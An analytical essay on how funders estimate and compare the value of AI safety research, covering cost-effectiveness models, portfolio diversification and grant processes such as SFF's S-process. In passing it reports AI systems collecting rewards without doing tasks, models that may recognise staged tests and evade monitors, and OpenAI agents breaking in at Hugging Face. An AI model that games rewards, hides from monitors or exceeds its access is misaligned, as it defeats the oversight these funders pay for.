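These are the results next to those from the companion evaluation, *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, and two comparison cases in which a funder simply pays a very able person to work on trojans:

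| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening social at the NeurIPS conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| One scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
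| One PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship for school pupils | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

Taken literally, the estimate implies that a $5,200 party produces more safety research than half a million dollars paid to a scientist ten times as able as the average. The party ranks so high because it cost about $15 per person, attracted many professors, and was assumed to influence every attendee's research very slightly for the rest of their career. The attendance figure is a rough count of people who stayed longer than five minutes.

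I doubt many grantmakers would believe this. But even if the nudge were a hundred times smaller, the party would still score 290 against the scientist's 170, so they would have to argue that the effect is practically nil. A survey of what attendees worked on before and after the party could settle that. The analysts didn't recommend spending the budget on parties, because a party can't absorb much more money.

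They describe most of their inputs as first-pass guesses, made after "a short moment of thought" and then adjusted to make the numbers consistent. The model leaves out threshold effects, where nothing happens until enough people work on a problem, and interactions between programmes. They asked practitioners how far a programme changed people's topics, though they would have preferred to compare participants' research records with those of a control group. They warn that switching between two plausible views about which topics matter can change the final result more than a thousandfold.

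That last limit matters most for ranking research. The analysts also modelled an imaginary prize, a bit cheaper than the trojan competition, for work on power aversion, meaning AI systems that don't seek power. They rated this topic at 100, compared with 10 for trojans, and the estimated benefit was 490 QARYs, compared with 26. A funder who used these estimates to choose between the two topics would be relying on the Center's own opinion, entered at the start. The QARY is helpful for deciding how to buy research after the topic has been chosen. It remains a proxy, because nobody knows how much harm a year of research prevents.

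### Problems of unknown difficulty

To compare lines of research by what they might achieve, a funder needs a numerical estimate of each one's tractability. Cotton-Barratt showed that a usable estimate is possible even when nobody knows whether a problem will take $200 million or $50 billion to solve.

He treats a problem as having a fixed but unknown price D. Spend less than D and you get nothing; spend D and the problem is solved. If you can't guess even the order of magnitude of D, then it's reasonable to spread your belief evenly across orders of magnitude, so that a price between $100 million and $1 billion is as likely as one between $1 billion and $10 billion. This is a log-uniform distribution. Drawn on a logarithmic scale it is a flat box, which isn't quite what anybody believes, but Cotton-Barratt thinks it is close enough over the middle of the range. If the box runs from L to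 U, raising total spending from x to y adds

ln(y/x) / ln(U/L)

to the chance of success. Each doubling of total spending is then worth the same.

Suppose, with invented figures, that solving some alignment problem costs between $100 million and $100 billion, and that the true cost is equally likely to fall within any doubling in that range. Funders have spent $1 billion without solving it, and somebody offers another $10 million. Before any work began, the chance that this $10 million would be the money that solved the problem was ln(1.01)/ln(1000), or about 0.14%. Because the first $1 billion failed, the cost must be above $1 billion. The remaining range covers a factor of 100 instead of 1,000, so the chance rises to ln(1.01)/ln(100), or about 0.22%.

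If funders had spent only $100 million, the same $10 million would have bought ln(1.1)/ln(1000), or about 1.4 percentage points, more than six times as much. This calculation quantifies the usual argument for funding neglected problems.

The upper limit on what the solution might cost matters much less. Raising it tenfold, from $100 billion to $1 trillion, lowers the 0.22 only to 0.14. In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Cotton-Barratt built on this to derive a formula for the value of an extra dollar, kB/z. B is the benefit of having the solution a year earlier, z is the total spent so far, and k is p/ln(U/z), where p is the chance of success by the time spending reaches U. He noticed that the formula contains the three familiar criteria, though he had not aimed for them: B is importance, 1/z is neglectedness and k is tractability. Because k depends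 on a logarithm, a bad guess about difficulty usually distorts the estimate less than a bad guess about importance or neglectedness.

His example is nuclear fusion, for which he uses annual spending instead of total past spending because other funders' budgets are growing too. If annual spending is $5 billion, the benefit is $1,000 billion a year, and there is an even chance of success by the time spending has grown a hundredfold, an extra dollar returns about $22 to society. If spending had to grow ten-thousandfold for the same chance, the return would still be about $11. For research on a catastrophe, B would be the harm expected in one year, which a solution would avoid by arriving a year sooner.

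The formula fails in several cases, some of which Cotton-Barratt lists. In one, the problem has no solution at any price. If the chance that a solution exists was 50% at the outset, it falls to 40% after $1 billion of failed work, and the next $10 million then adds 0.09 percentage points to the chance of success instead of 0.22. This case may apply to alignment, since nobody has shown that people can reliably supervise a system much more capable than they are.

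Some work has no threshold. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of a pile of rubbish in a backyard, where each extra dollar removes about as much as the last. Hiring more staff to run an established safety test is closer to clearing rubbish than to work with a threshold, such as fusion. For work like this safety testing, past spending is a poor guide to the effect of the next dollar.

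When *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site, one reader raised a related objection by asking whether technical progress is really all or nothing. Interpretability is a counterexample, because a method that explains half of what a model does may be of some use. Cotton-Barratt answers that returns should still be roughly logarithmic for whole fields, which contain many problems of different difficulty. The estimate is also most sensitive to z, which is partly unknown because the companies don't publish what they spend on safety.

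In the box example, spending a billion without success shows only that the price is higher than a billion. But researchers usually fail with a particular approach, and then they can't tell whether the approach was bad or the problem is hard. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026), an economic theory paper, models somebody who can keep working on old approaches or spend resources to think of new ones. Each approach is either valid or flawed, and all of them share the same unknown difficulty, so failure on one makes the others look less promising.

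In a simplified example with invented numbers, the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and half of all approaches are valid. A year on a valid approach succeeds 80% of the time if the problem is easy and 10% if it's hard. If the first approach fails after a year, a new one has about an 18.5% chance of success, down from 22.5% at the start, because the failure makes it more likely that the problem is hard. Another year on the first approach has only an 8% chance, so it makes sense to switch.

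But if enough approaches fail, the problem is almost certainly hard. One failed year on a hard problem shows little about an approach, so a second year on it has a 4.7% chance of success, against 5% for a first year on a new approach. If thinking of a new approach takes any effort, going back is the better choice. Wu proves that the best policy alternates between new ideas and abandoned ones, whereas if the difficulty is known, nobody should ever go back. So a funder shouldn't permanently rule out a line of research because it disappointed once, especially if everything tried since has disappointed too.

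### Which probabilities cancel

The most disputed number in AI safety is the probability of the catastrophe itself, which some researchers doubt anyone can estimate. Often a funder doesn't need it. Call this probability P and the harm H. Let q be the share of P that comes through the kind of failure a project addresses, r the fraction of that share the project would remove, and c the cost. The project's value per dollar is

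P × H × q × r / c.

If two projects address the same hazard, both values contain P × H, which cancels when one is divided by the other. The ratio then depends only on each project's q × r / c.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that spending $10 million on detecting scheming would remove 0.5% of the risk from models that scheme, and spending $10 million on protecting weights would remove 2% of the risk from stolen models. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, with 60% of it coming from scheming and 20% from theft, the scheming project lowers the overall risk by 0.03 percentage points and the security project lowers it by 0.04. If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, with the same shares, the reductions are 0.003 and 0.004 points. The security project ranks first in both cases, so an optimist and a pessimist can agree on the ranking without agreeing on P.

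They do have to agree on how the risk is divided among the routes. If scheming accounts for 80% of the danger and theft for 10%, the scheming project lowers the risk by 0.04 points and the security project by 0.02, so the order reverses. The route probabilities affect every comparison between projects that address different failures, and they are about as hard to estimate as P. I think they get too little attention. Many people have published their probability of doom, but a funder choosing between scheming research and weight security would learn more from how they divide that probability among the routes.

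The level of risk cancels out of the ranking only when it is fairly low, or when the routes to catastrophe can't both occur. Suppose there are two independent routes, either of which is enough for a catastrophe, so that blocking one helps only if the other doesn't happen. If their probabilities are 9% and 6%, cutting the first by a tenth does about 1.5 times as much good as cutting the second by a tenth. If they are 90% and 60%, it does six times as much good, even though the ratio between them is the same. People who give a high P may also do so because they expect a particular route, such as scheming. In that case P and q express the same belief, and the optimist and the pessimist will disagree about the order.

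P, the probability of the disaster, matters again when the projects being compared address different hazards. A test that stops models from helping to make a pathogen and a method for keeping control of a model prevent different disasters, so a funder choosing between them needs to estimate the probability and size of each disaster. The same is true of choosing between AI safety and malaria. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.1% rather than 10%, the estimated cost-effectiveness of AI safety work is a hundred times lower, but the ranking of projects within AI safety may not change.

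Economists' estimates of how much society should spend on AI safety in total depend almost entirely on the risk they assume. In one scenario in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the risk of extinction keeps rising as AI makes people richer. An ideal planner in that scenario would never develop the technology, and would give up almost all consumption every year to eliminate the risk. Actual spending is close to zero by comparison, so the paper concludes that the world is vastly underinvesting. If the risk is assumed to be near zero, the same calculation justifies spending almost nothing. Neither estimate would help a funder choose between interpretability and control research.

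### The search for an AI safety GiveWell

In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whether anybody publishes cost-effectiveness figures for AI safety charities, as GiveWell does for global health. He meant statements such as "$10 million to this group would cut the risk of extinction by 2035 by 0.01 to 0.1%". The thread, *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (2025), is a good record of why nobody published such figures.

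Michael Dickens, one of the people who replied, said that no estimate could come close to GiveWell's rigour. Someone could make a very rough estimate, but they would have to make up uncertain inputs that readers would disagree about, and changing those inputs would greatly change the result. He still thought such estimates were underrated. Nuño Sempere had made some in 2021, but hardly anyone else had made any since.

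Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and earlier at GiveWell, said that cost-effectiveness estimates for AI safety work go out of date quickly. One of the studies GiveWell relies on took eight years from start to publication, about two and a half times as long as ChatGPT had existed. AI safety methods can go in and out of fashion in less time than that. She also thought too few small donors would act on the estimates.

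Austin Chen, the founder of Manifund, a crowdfunding site for charitable projects, gave other reasons why few estimates are published. He said that few people are good at this kind of analysis, that it takes a thick skin to publish criticism of colleagues in a small field, and that large funders gain little by publishing their estimates. An adviser at Longview Philanthropy confirmed that it uses cost-effectiveness estimates when advising donors who give more than $100,000 a year. So part of the explanation is that estimates exist but donors outside a small circle don't see them.

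Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, suggested an intermediate approach in which an evaluator states a set of assumptions, estimates what an extra million dollars would achieve under those assumptions, and then repeats this for other sets. This applies the cancellation argument by fixing the route probabilities before comparing projects.

*'GiveWell for AI Safety'*, by a writer who looked into a charity evaluator for Manifund, set out to estimate the value of extra donations to more than 50 organisations. The writer spent about 20 hours on it and produced a classification instead of estimates. "Guarding" covers tests, audits and policies that block unsafe models, and "robustness" covers methods that make the models themselves safer. The writer then listed 13 nonprofits doing robustness work with superintelligent systems in mind, found six that were openly asking for donations, and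 was "pretty unsure" how to rank them.

Twenty hours is a short test, and the writer said that a hundred would probably have led to different conclusions. But the obstacles would have remained. Often the only public information about an organisation was its own appeal for money. Donors also worry that if the large funders turned a project down, they had a good reason. Those funders rarely explain their decisions, so an outsider can't tell a bad project from one they never looked at. The piece ends by suggesting features Manifund could add, such as a place for experts to comment anonymously.

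By April 2026, according to Chen's update in the same thread, Manifund had published only one cost-effectiveness analysis, of YouTube channels about AI safety, and was not preparing any others. He pointed to grantmaking.ai, a project he advises that began in 2026. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes it as a cross between Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GiveWell. Organisations keep a public profile that shows, for example, how many months of money they have left, and experienced reviewers publish their favourites with reasons. The team planned to test the site with $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000 each. The site does not estimate harm avoided, so it is closer to published expert opinion than to GiveWell's spreadsheets. Donors can still see who recommended what and check later how it went.

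*Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* is the closest thing to a numerical ranking in 2026. It was published by an employee of FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasting software, and covers 18 proposals that were open for funding on 31 July. For each proposal, the software estimated the chance that an outsider would put the work to a use that takes significant resources by the end of 2028 if the donor gave none, part, or all of the sum. For Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI models, it estimated that a $1.96 million grant would raise the chance of two leading companies or government safety institutes documenting its tools in official tests from 21% to 31%.

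Comparing a project's chances with and without the grant is better than asking only whether it will succeed, because some projects will succeed anyway. Timaeus, a research group, had an estimated 46% chance with no money from the donor and 49% with the full grant. But the projects' intended outcomes differ so much that their gains can't be ranked. ControlAI, a campaign group, came first with a gain of 31 points for $1 million, while AI Safety Camp, a training programme, gained 10 points for $50,000. Per dollar, the camp gained more than six times as much, but this comparison treats two adopted research outputs as equal to 250 parliamentarians' signatures. The author says that the order doesn't imply worthiness and that uptake isn't the same as impact.

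Donors who would rather leave the choice to a fund can't yet get an independent view of the Transformative AI Fund, one of the newer options. According to its *Effective Altruism Funds* page, Giving What We Can doesn't evaluate individual charities and will probably first review this fund in early 2027, once the fund has a record of grants.

### When the inputs are invented

Dickens objected that if the inputs are made up, whoever makes them up decides the answer. The Center for AI Safety's relevance ratings show that this can happen. But it also happens when nobody writes the inputs down, and those unstated inputs can often be worked out from the decision.

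In the earlier invented problem with $1 billion behind it, another $10 million buys 0.22 points. If a second problem of the same kind had only $100 million behind it, the same $10 million would buy 1.4 points. A funder who gives the money to the first problem must believe that solving it would be worth at least 6.4 times as much as solving the second, or that the box model is wrong for one of them. She may have good grounds for either belief, but if she has never seen the 6.4 figure, she has probably never considered the question.

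I find this a convincing reason to write the numbers down, but not to fund whatever ranks first. An experienced grantmaker may know things about a team that she can't turn into an input, and ranking by rough figures favors projects that were overestimated. Suppose that 20 projects are equally good, and each estimate is typically off by a factor of ten in either direction. The top-ranked project will then appear about 70 times better than it is. The more proposals a funder compares, the more likely it is that the top one ranks first partly because its value was overestimated.

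*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* quotes a charity evaluator that prefers strong evidence that a donation does a lot of good to weak evidence that it does far more. The evaluator complains that explicit formulas seldom include a Bayesian adjustment, which moves each estimate towards what is normal for projects of its kind, and moves it further when the estimate is less reliable. On a logarithmic scale, the adjusted figure is the estimate multiplied by v/(v + e), where v is the variance of true cost-effectiveness among projects and e is the variance of the error.

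A funder might have to choose between a speculative project estimated at 1,000 times the typical grant and a modest one estimated at 10 times. The first estimate could easily be off by a factor of 30 either way, which is about the uncertainty the Center for AI Safety reported for topic relevance, while the second is off by less than a factor of two. How far each estimate should be shrunk towards the typical grant also depends on how much projects really differ. Open Philanthropy looked at five collections of estimates for health and social programmes and found that one standard deviation corresponded to a factor of 5 to 10, which it thought was too high because errors in the estimates inflate it. With a factor of 5, the speculative project shrinks from 1,000 to about 3, and the modest one from 10 to about 8. With a factor of 10, they are almost level, at 8.4 and 8.7. If AI safety projects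 differ by a factor of 30, the speculative project comes out ahead, at 32 to the modest one's 9.

Nobody has a comparable collection for AI safety research, so the choice between these factors is itself a guess.

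## Judging the portfolio as a whole

A funder who ranks proposals one at a time can end up with fifty sound projects that would all fail for the same reason. Some funders and researchers therefore judge the research portfolio, meaning everything a funder supports at one time, and don't require each project to look likely to succeed. They give two reasons, which people often confuse. The first is that a few very large successes can make up for many failures. The second is that nobody knows which assumptions about future AI systems are right, so it makes sense to fund research that rests on different ones.

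### Hits-based giving

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wrote in *Hits-based giving* (2016) that the organisation would support work more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. He suspected that much of the best philanthropy fails, and that a small number of enormous successes make up for the failures.

Suppose ten speculative grants cost $1 million each. Nine achieve nothing and the tenth does $50 million of good, so the portfolio returns $5 per dollar. Ten safe grants of the same size that each do $2 million of good return $2 per dollar. The speculative portfolio does two and a half times as much good, even though nine of its ten grants fail.

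GiveWell's usual filters work badly for a hits-based funder. If a line of research already has strong evidence and the support of most experts, other funders have probably noticed it, so an extra grant changes little. Most neglected opportunities have little evidence or few supporters. Expert panels can also be biased against them, as the medical reviewers in Boudreau's experiment were when they gave lower scores to the most novel proposals. At a research event that Open Philanthropy (2017) held in San Francisco, Karnofsky called hits-based giving a consistent theme of the organisation's work.

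Start-up investors take a similar approach, but they learn which company was the hit when somebody buys it or its share price soars. A funder of AI safety research may never find out, which makes the approach hard to refute. If she expects nine failures in ten, no single failure counts against her, and she would see 20 failures in a row 12% of the time even if her estimate were right.

A funder could make claims about her portfolio testable by writing down each grant's probability of success. If she gives 100 independent grants a 10% chance each, and those estimates are right, she should expect about ten successes and would see three or fewer less than 1% of the time. Somebody would have to decide in advance what counts as a success, and in this field that would be a proxy for preventing the disaster.

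The approach also relies on rough, very high estimates, which shrink most when a funder adjusts them for error. A 10% chance of doing 1,000 times as much good as a typical grant is worth 100 typical grants, and a 0.1% chance is worth one. Hardly anyone can tell these two chances apart by reading a proposal.

### Covering different assumptions

Hits-based giving doesn't require variety, since a funder who cares only about expected value could put all her money into ten versions of the same long shot. The case for variety comes from uncertainty about what future AI will be like. The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna made this case early, arguing in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (2017) that safety research on future systems has to guess at their design, so different teams should work from different guesses.

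Her main example is how closely future systems will resemble today's. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it, and today's systems find ways to collect the reward without doing the task. If highly capable AI works the same way, it will probably find cleverer ways to do this, and experiments on today's systems will be useful. If it works differently, researchers may do better to derive safety properties from first principles or look for other designs.

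Krakovna also asked whether people should write down what they want an AI system to do or let it learn this from data, and whether a system should be one unified agent or many separately trained parts that check each other. She judged the work on modular systems to be neglected. She thought an approach that other researchers doubt can still be worth funding if nobody else is working from the same assumptions, and she applied this to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose mathematical work was controversial. For the same reason, she liked the idea of a lottery among proposals that pass a quality check.

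One of the projects on her 2017 map had taught a simulated agent to do a backflip by learning from people's preferences. The method grew into the human feedback training that companies now use for chatbots. This is weak evidence for funding several approaches at once, since anybody can pick out the winner afterwards.

Krakovna wrote about the field, but a single company can apply the same reasoning. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) describes a research programme meant to be useful whether making AI safe turns out to be easy or extremely difficult. In the optimistic case, known techniques are nearly enough. In the intermediate case, alignment takes a great deal of work but can be done. In the pessimistic case it can't be done, and the useful research is whatever shows this clearly enough to make people stop development. The company didn't say how likely each case was, and hoped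 that later evidence would show which one is real. Safety tests are therefore worth having in all three.

The essay describes what Anthropic intended in 2023 and doesn't show how the company divides its research budget today. The company papers that Delaney and colleagues counted focused heavily on human feedback and interpretability.

If every doubling of total spending is worth about the same, as Cotton-Barratt assumes, each case's share of the money should match its share of the expected benefit. Suppose a funder gives the easy case a 50% chance, the intermediate case 30% and the hard case 20%. She thinks a solution would do a fifth as much good in the easy case as in the intermediate one, because companies would probably have found it anyway, and half as much in the hard case, because it may come too late. Multiplying each case's probability by its relative benefit gives weights of 0.1,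 0.3 and 0.1, so the best split is 60% for the intermediate case and 20% each for the hard case and the easy case, even though she thinks the easy case is the most likely.

That split applies to everyone's combined spending, so if companies already pay for most of the work that suits the easy case, a foundation should spend almost all of its money on the other two. Delaney and colleagues make this argument when they advise outside funders to support different research from the companies. They add that funders should often back "moonshots", which probably won't work but would matter a great deal if they did.

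OpenAI gave a similar reason when it helped fund the Alignment Project. Its own researchers have access to the largest models and a lot of computing power, so they concentrate on methods that need both. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI lists complexity theory, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography among the project's subjects, and calls for outside work that is "uncorrelated" with its own. If OpenAI's methods fail, the outside work should still have a chance of succeeding.

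The money went to proposals that expert reviewers had already vetted, and OpenAI had no say in the selection, which gives some protection against a company choosing outsiders who share its views. But the work of separate groups is uncorrelated only if their approaches can fail for different reasons.

### Five approaches with a 10% chance each

How much variety is worth depends on how the failures are related. Take five approaches, each with a 10% chance of working, and suppose that one success would be enough to prevent the catastrophe. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

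1 − (1 − 0.1)^5 = 41%.

Suppose that all five approaches rest on one assumption, for example that a model's written reasoning shows what it is really doing, and that this assumption is 50% likely to be true. Each approach then has a 20% chance of success if the assumption holds and none if it doesn't, so the chance of at least one success is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8^5), or 34%. If all five always succeed or fail together, the chance is 10%, so the funder has in effect paid five times for one approach.

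The chance that at least one approach works is higher than under independence if each works in a different scenario and only one scenario can be real. The successes then can't overlap, so their chances add up to 50%. Krakovna and Anthropic aim for this when they try to cover competing accounts of the future.

The table also shows the chance that at least two approaches work.

| How the five approaches are related | At least one works | At least two work |
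|---|---|---|
| Each suits a different, rival scenario | 50% | 0% |
| Independent | 41% | 8% |
| All rest on one assumption that is 50% likely | 34% | 13% |
| Stand or fall together | 10% | 10% |

Every row has the same expected number of successes, one half, but the rows differ in whether the successes come together or separately. If one success is enough, a funder should want them spread out. If society needs two, approaches with a shared assumption do best. Safety may well need more than one success. A method that reliably makes models obedient doesn't help much if somebody can steal a model and remove its safeguards, so alignment and security might both have to work. If instead each success removes a separate part of the risk, and the parts add up, correlation doesn't affect the expected benefit.

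People who argue for diversification usually assume that one good solution would be enough. This seems reasonable when comparing several routes to alignment, but less so when comparing alignment with protecting a model's weights.

Shared assumptions also limit what more money can buy. Twenty independent approaches, each with a 10% chance of success, would give an 88% chance that at least one succeeds. If all twenty depended on the same assumption, and it had a 50% chance of being true, that figure would fall to 49%, and no number of such approaches could raise it above 50%. If a funder already had five approaches that depend on the assumption, a sixth would add 3.3 percentage points to the chance of success. An approach that didn't depend on it would add 6.6 points with the same 10% chance, and would still add about 3.3 points with only a 5% chance. So a funder can rationally prefer a project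 that looks half as likely to work, which a ranking of separate projects would not show.

### Why nobody can measure the correlations

Favoring projects that differ from the rest requires knowing which projects rely on the same assumption. Investors use years of daily prices to estimate how two stocks move together. Researchers have no such record for safety methods, because no method has yet succeeded or failed against the hazard.

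There are also many correlations to estimate. Five approaches make ten pairs, and the 105 research areas in the expert survey make 5,460. O'Brien and colleagues asked about the areas only one at a time, and the correlations can't be worked out from separate scores. In every row of the table, each of the five approaches has a 10% chance, yet the chance that at least one works ranges from 10% to 50%.

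It matters whether two monitoring methods would fail together in a situation nobody has seen. Researchers can't measure that directly, but they could run both methods on the same staged attacks by current models and count how often both miss. Methods that make different mistakes in these tests could still fail together on a model that can recognise the staging.

Krakovna's map of assumptions is a substitute for measurement. A funder can use it to see what each approach assumes and avoid funding too many that share an assumption. This is sensible, but the map includes only assumptions that somebody has written down, and some of the most important may not be technical. For example, every approach needs developers to adopt it in time. If there is a 60% chance that they will, and each approach's 10% chance of success already includes this, then five approaches that are otherwise independent have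 a 36% chance of at least one useful success, not 41%. No portfolio of technical research could have more than a 60% chance, and only work on adoption would raise that limit.

### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund divides its money

Since nobody can calculate the best spread, one funder relies on people who disagree. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money for Jaan Tallinn, an early engineer at Skype who became a technology investor. Its method is the S-process, with S for simulation. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*, Tallinn developed it with Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka. It works like this:

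1. Applicants describe their work and how much money they could use. Those who win a small early award, a speculation grant, are sure of a place in the round.
2. Each recommender, or grant evaluator, draws a curve for every application she wants to fund, showing what each further dollar would be worth. She sets the value of the first dollar, the sum beyond which more money would be useless, and how the curve bends in between. The curve can only go down.
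3. The recommenders read each other's notes and meet several times. The software shows where their curves differ most, so they know what to argue about, and they redraw the curves as they go.
4. Tallinn draws the same kind of curve for each recommender, showing how much he values letting that person direct another dollar.
5. The program hands out the money in small steps, such as $1,000. Each step goes to the recommender whom Tallinn values most at that point, and she passes it to the application that is highest on her own curves. Both values then fall a little, and the program repeats this until the budget is gone.
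6. Tallinn looks at the result, can change the amounts, and decides what to pay.

The S-process differs from a panel in its fifth step. Suppose that six recommenders direct $100,000 each. All six value a testing group at 4 for the first dollar, falling in a straight line to zero at $1 million. One also values a theory group at 10, falling to zero at $200,000, while the other five value it at zero. That recommender gives her whole $100,000 to the theory group, because even her last dollar there is worth 5. If the program averaged the six curves instead, the theory group would start at 1.7 and get about $5,000.

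The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) confirms that this is deliberate. The fund prefers grants that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund" over grants that everybody likes. In that round, it recommended $119,000 for the Charter Cities Institute even though two recommenders publicly disendorsed the grant. It also recommended $288,000 for Green-Lowe's group, the Center for AI Policy.

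The 2025 results show how much money a few enthusiasts can direct. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) covers $34.33 million allocated by twelve recommenders, six on the main track, three on a "fairness" track and three on a "freedom" track. The freedom track had an estimated budget of $2–4 million, but its three recommenders directed $13.99 million, or 41% of the total, including $1.56 million of MIRI's $1.61 million. The program also ran a simulated recommender that used the average of everyone's value curves, and it directed only $3.58 million. Nearly three quarters of the $919,000 for FAR AI, a safety research nonprofit, came from this simulated recommender, which suggests broad support. It gave MIRI nothing, which is harder to interpret. The average opinion of MIRI may have been low, or the freedom recommenders may already have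 given it enough that the average curve placed no value on more.

### Where the method goes wrong

Letting one enthusiastic recommender get a project funded suits research whose worst outcome is wasted money, but not research that could do harm, such as work that makes models more dangerous in order to study them. If each of twelve independent recommenders had a 5% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one would back it is 46%. Disendorsement doesn't stop the grant, so the only remaining safeguard is Tallinn's final decision.

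The curves can also favor applicants who ask for more. Suppose two equally good groups ask for $1 million and $100,000. If a recommender draws each group's curve as a straight line that reaches zero at the sum requested, and the money runs out when the next dollar is worth half as much as the first, the first group gets $500,000 and the second gets $50,000. A recommender who notices this can correct for it by bending the curve.

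A recommender may not have time to seriously investigate every promising application. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has been a recommender several times, says this was impossible in the 2024 and 2025 rounds, although he worked well beyond the required hours. He concludes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025) that relying heavily on heuristics was inevitable. If twelve rushed recommenders use the same heuristics, such as trusting groups they have heard of, their mistakes will be correlated.

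The stored curves let the fund work out where the next dollar should go, which few other funders can do. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), the fund reran the program with an extra $5 million and then with an extra $15 million. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, would get $780,000 of the first sum but only $950,000 of the second, so the recommenders thought it was close to having enough. METR, which measures AI models' abilities, would go from $220,000 to $1.21 million. A ranked list wouldn't show that METR could still use a lot more money after SecureBio had run out of good uses for it. The $15 million results are less certain because the fund had to extrapolate how much Tallinn would trust each recommender with the last $10 million.

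### What funders count as a hit

If hits-based giving works, a funder's record should contain a few enormous successes among many failures. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, published eight months after Karnofsky's essay, Wildeford (2016) proposed a study to count these successes and offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry it out.

Funders' published retrospectives don't give such a count. In 2025, Coefficient Giving listed nine "wins" from a decade of grants in AI safety and security. Besides MATS and Redwood Research, they include Cybench, a set of hacking tests that developers and government institutes use before a model's release, and LAB-Bench, which does the same for biology. The list includes Epoch AI because newspapers and the UK government cite its data on AI progress, and BlueDot Impact because more than 4,500 people have taken its courses.

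Cybench is the most convincing of these nine successes, because outsiders with no stake in the grant chose to use it for decisions about real models. Citations show that people read Epoch's work, but enrolments show only that people signed up. None of the nine is an estimate of how much the risk of a catastrophe has fallen. The article is an appeal to people who could give at least $250,000 a year, so it is unlikely to dwell on the failures.

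The record also doesn't show what share of grants succeeded. Coefficient Giving made more than 200 technical grants in 2025 alone, and nine good examples out of several hundred could mean a hit rate of 3% or, if the organisation left out many others, 50%. The record also doesn't show whether any of the nine was worth far more than the rest, which is the main thing that hits-based giving predicts. It is equally compatible with Karnofsky's theory and with steady, moderately useful grantmaking.

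The Survival and Flourishing Fund is more open about its decisions, since it publishes every organisation's total and how much each track contributed. The announcements show that MATS got $639,000 in 2024 and $289,000 in 2025, for example, but not whether the recommenders thought the first grant had worked.

Coefficient Giving's most useful admission is that it was slow to expand its grants for technical work. It says it is glad that a smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, was already paying for some of that work. Counting the successes among past grants would never reveal this kind of mistake, because it concerns grants the funder didn't make. This one came to light because another funder had supported the work.

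### How few donors there are

That episode is also the best evidence that concentration matters. When a field's largest funder is slow to recognise something, most of the field's money is slow to reach it. In the funder bulletin's figures for 2025, Coefficient Giving accounts for $400 million of $541 million, or 74%. Economists measure concentration by adding up the squares of the funders' shares. The inverse of that sum is the number of equal-sized funders that would give the same concentration, which is 1.8 for 2025. The forecasts for 2026 give 2.6, mainly because Longview Philanthropy and the OpenAI Foundation expect to give much more.

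One large funder can still hold a varied portfolio. Coefficient Giving has paid for control research at Redwood, software that proves that code is correct, and a new institute for mathematical AI safety. These projects rest on quite different assumptions, whereas several small funders can all fund the same fashionable topic. But a single funder can't diversify its own judgment. Its view of what matters is like the shared assumption in the five-approach example, which is 50% likely to be true, because every project the funder picks relies on it. A very large grant to one group, such as the one to Resolution, adds to this risk.

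Some of the gaps are deliberate. Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Coefficient Giving's money, declines to fund certain areas, such as, according to Coefficient Giving, some conservative groups that work on AI policy. Coefficient Giving says it can usually offer outside donors grants that are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety. That multiple may be too high, since Coefficient Giving wants those donors' money. But part of it arises because many grantees refuse to take more than half of their budget from one source, so a dollar from another donor lets them accept another from Good Ventures.

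The Survival and Flourishing Fund tries to create the same effect on purpose. In 2025, $9.7 million of the money it recommended (28%) was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the organisation finds other donors. Most of MIRI's award took this form. The pledges push groups to find new supporters, but they also favour groups that are good at fundraising. This puts shy theorists with unusual ideas at a disadvantage, though the S-process otherwise helps them.

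The Survival and Flourishing Fund's own recommendations all still depend on Tallinn. Its twelve recommenders spread the money widely, but he chooses them, decides how much to trust each one and can overrule the result. The fund expects to distribute $20–40 million in 2026, again with Tallinn as the funder. Shapira (2026), a recommender in this year's round, adds in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* that Tallinn is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, and is amused by the irony that Anthropic's growth funds work on extinction risk.

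Tallinn also helps to pay for the AI Safety Fund. According to the Frontier Model Forum, its other backers include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Schmidt Sciences, which has its own row in the bulletin's table. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is largely its share of OpenAI. So several funders that look separate in a table would all grow poorer if AI companies lost value. They might also be reluctant to back research that makes those companies look bad. No evidence here shows that they have been, and the money can support work that is awkward for AI companies. Stan reports that Redwood Research, which investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. If that grant ended, few other funders could replace it.

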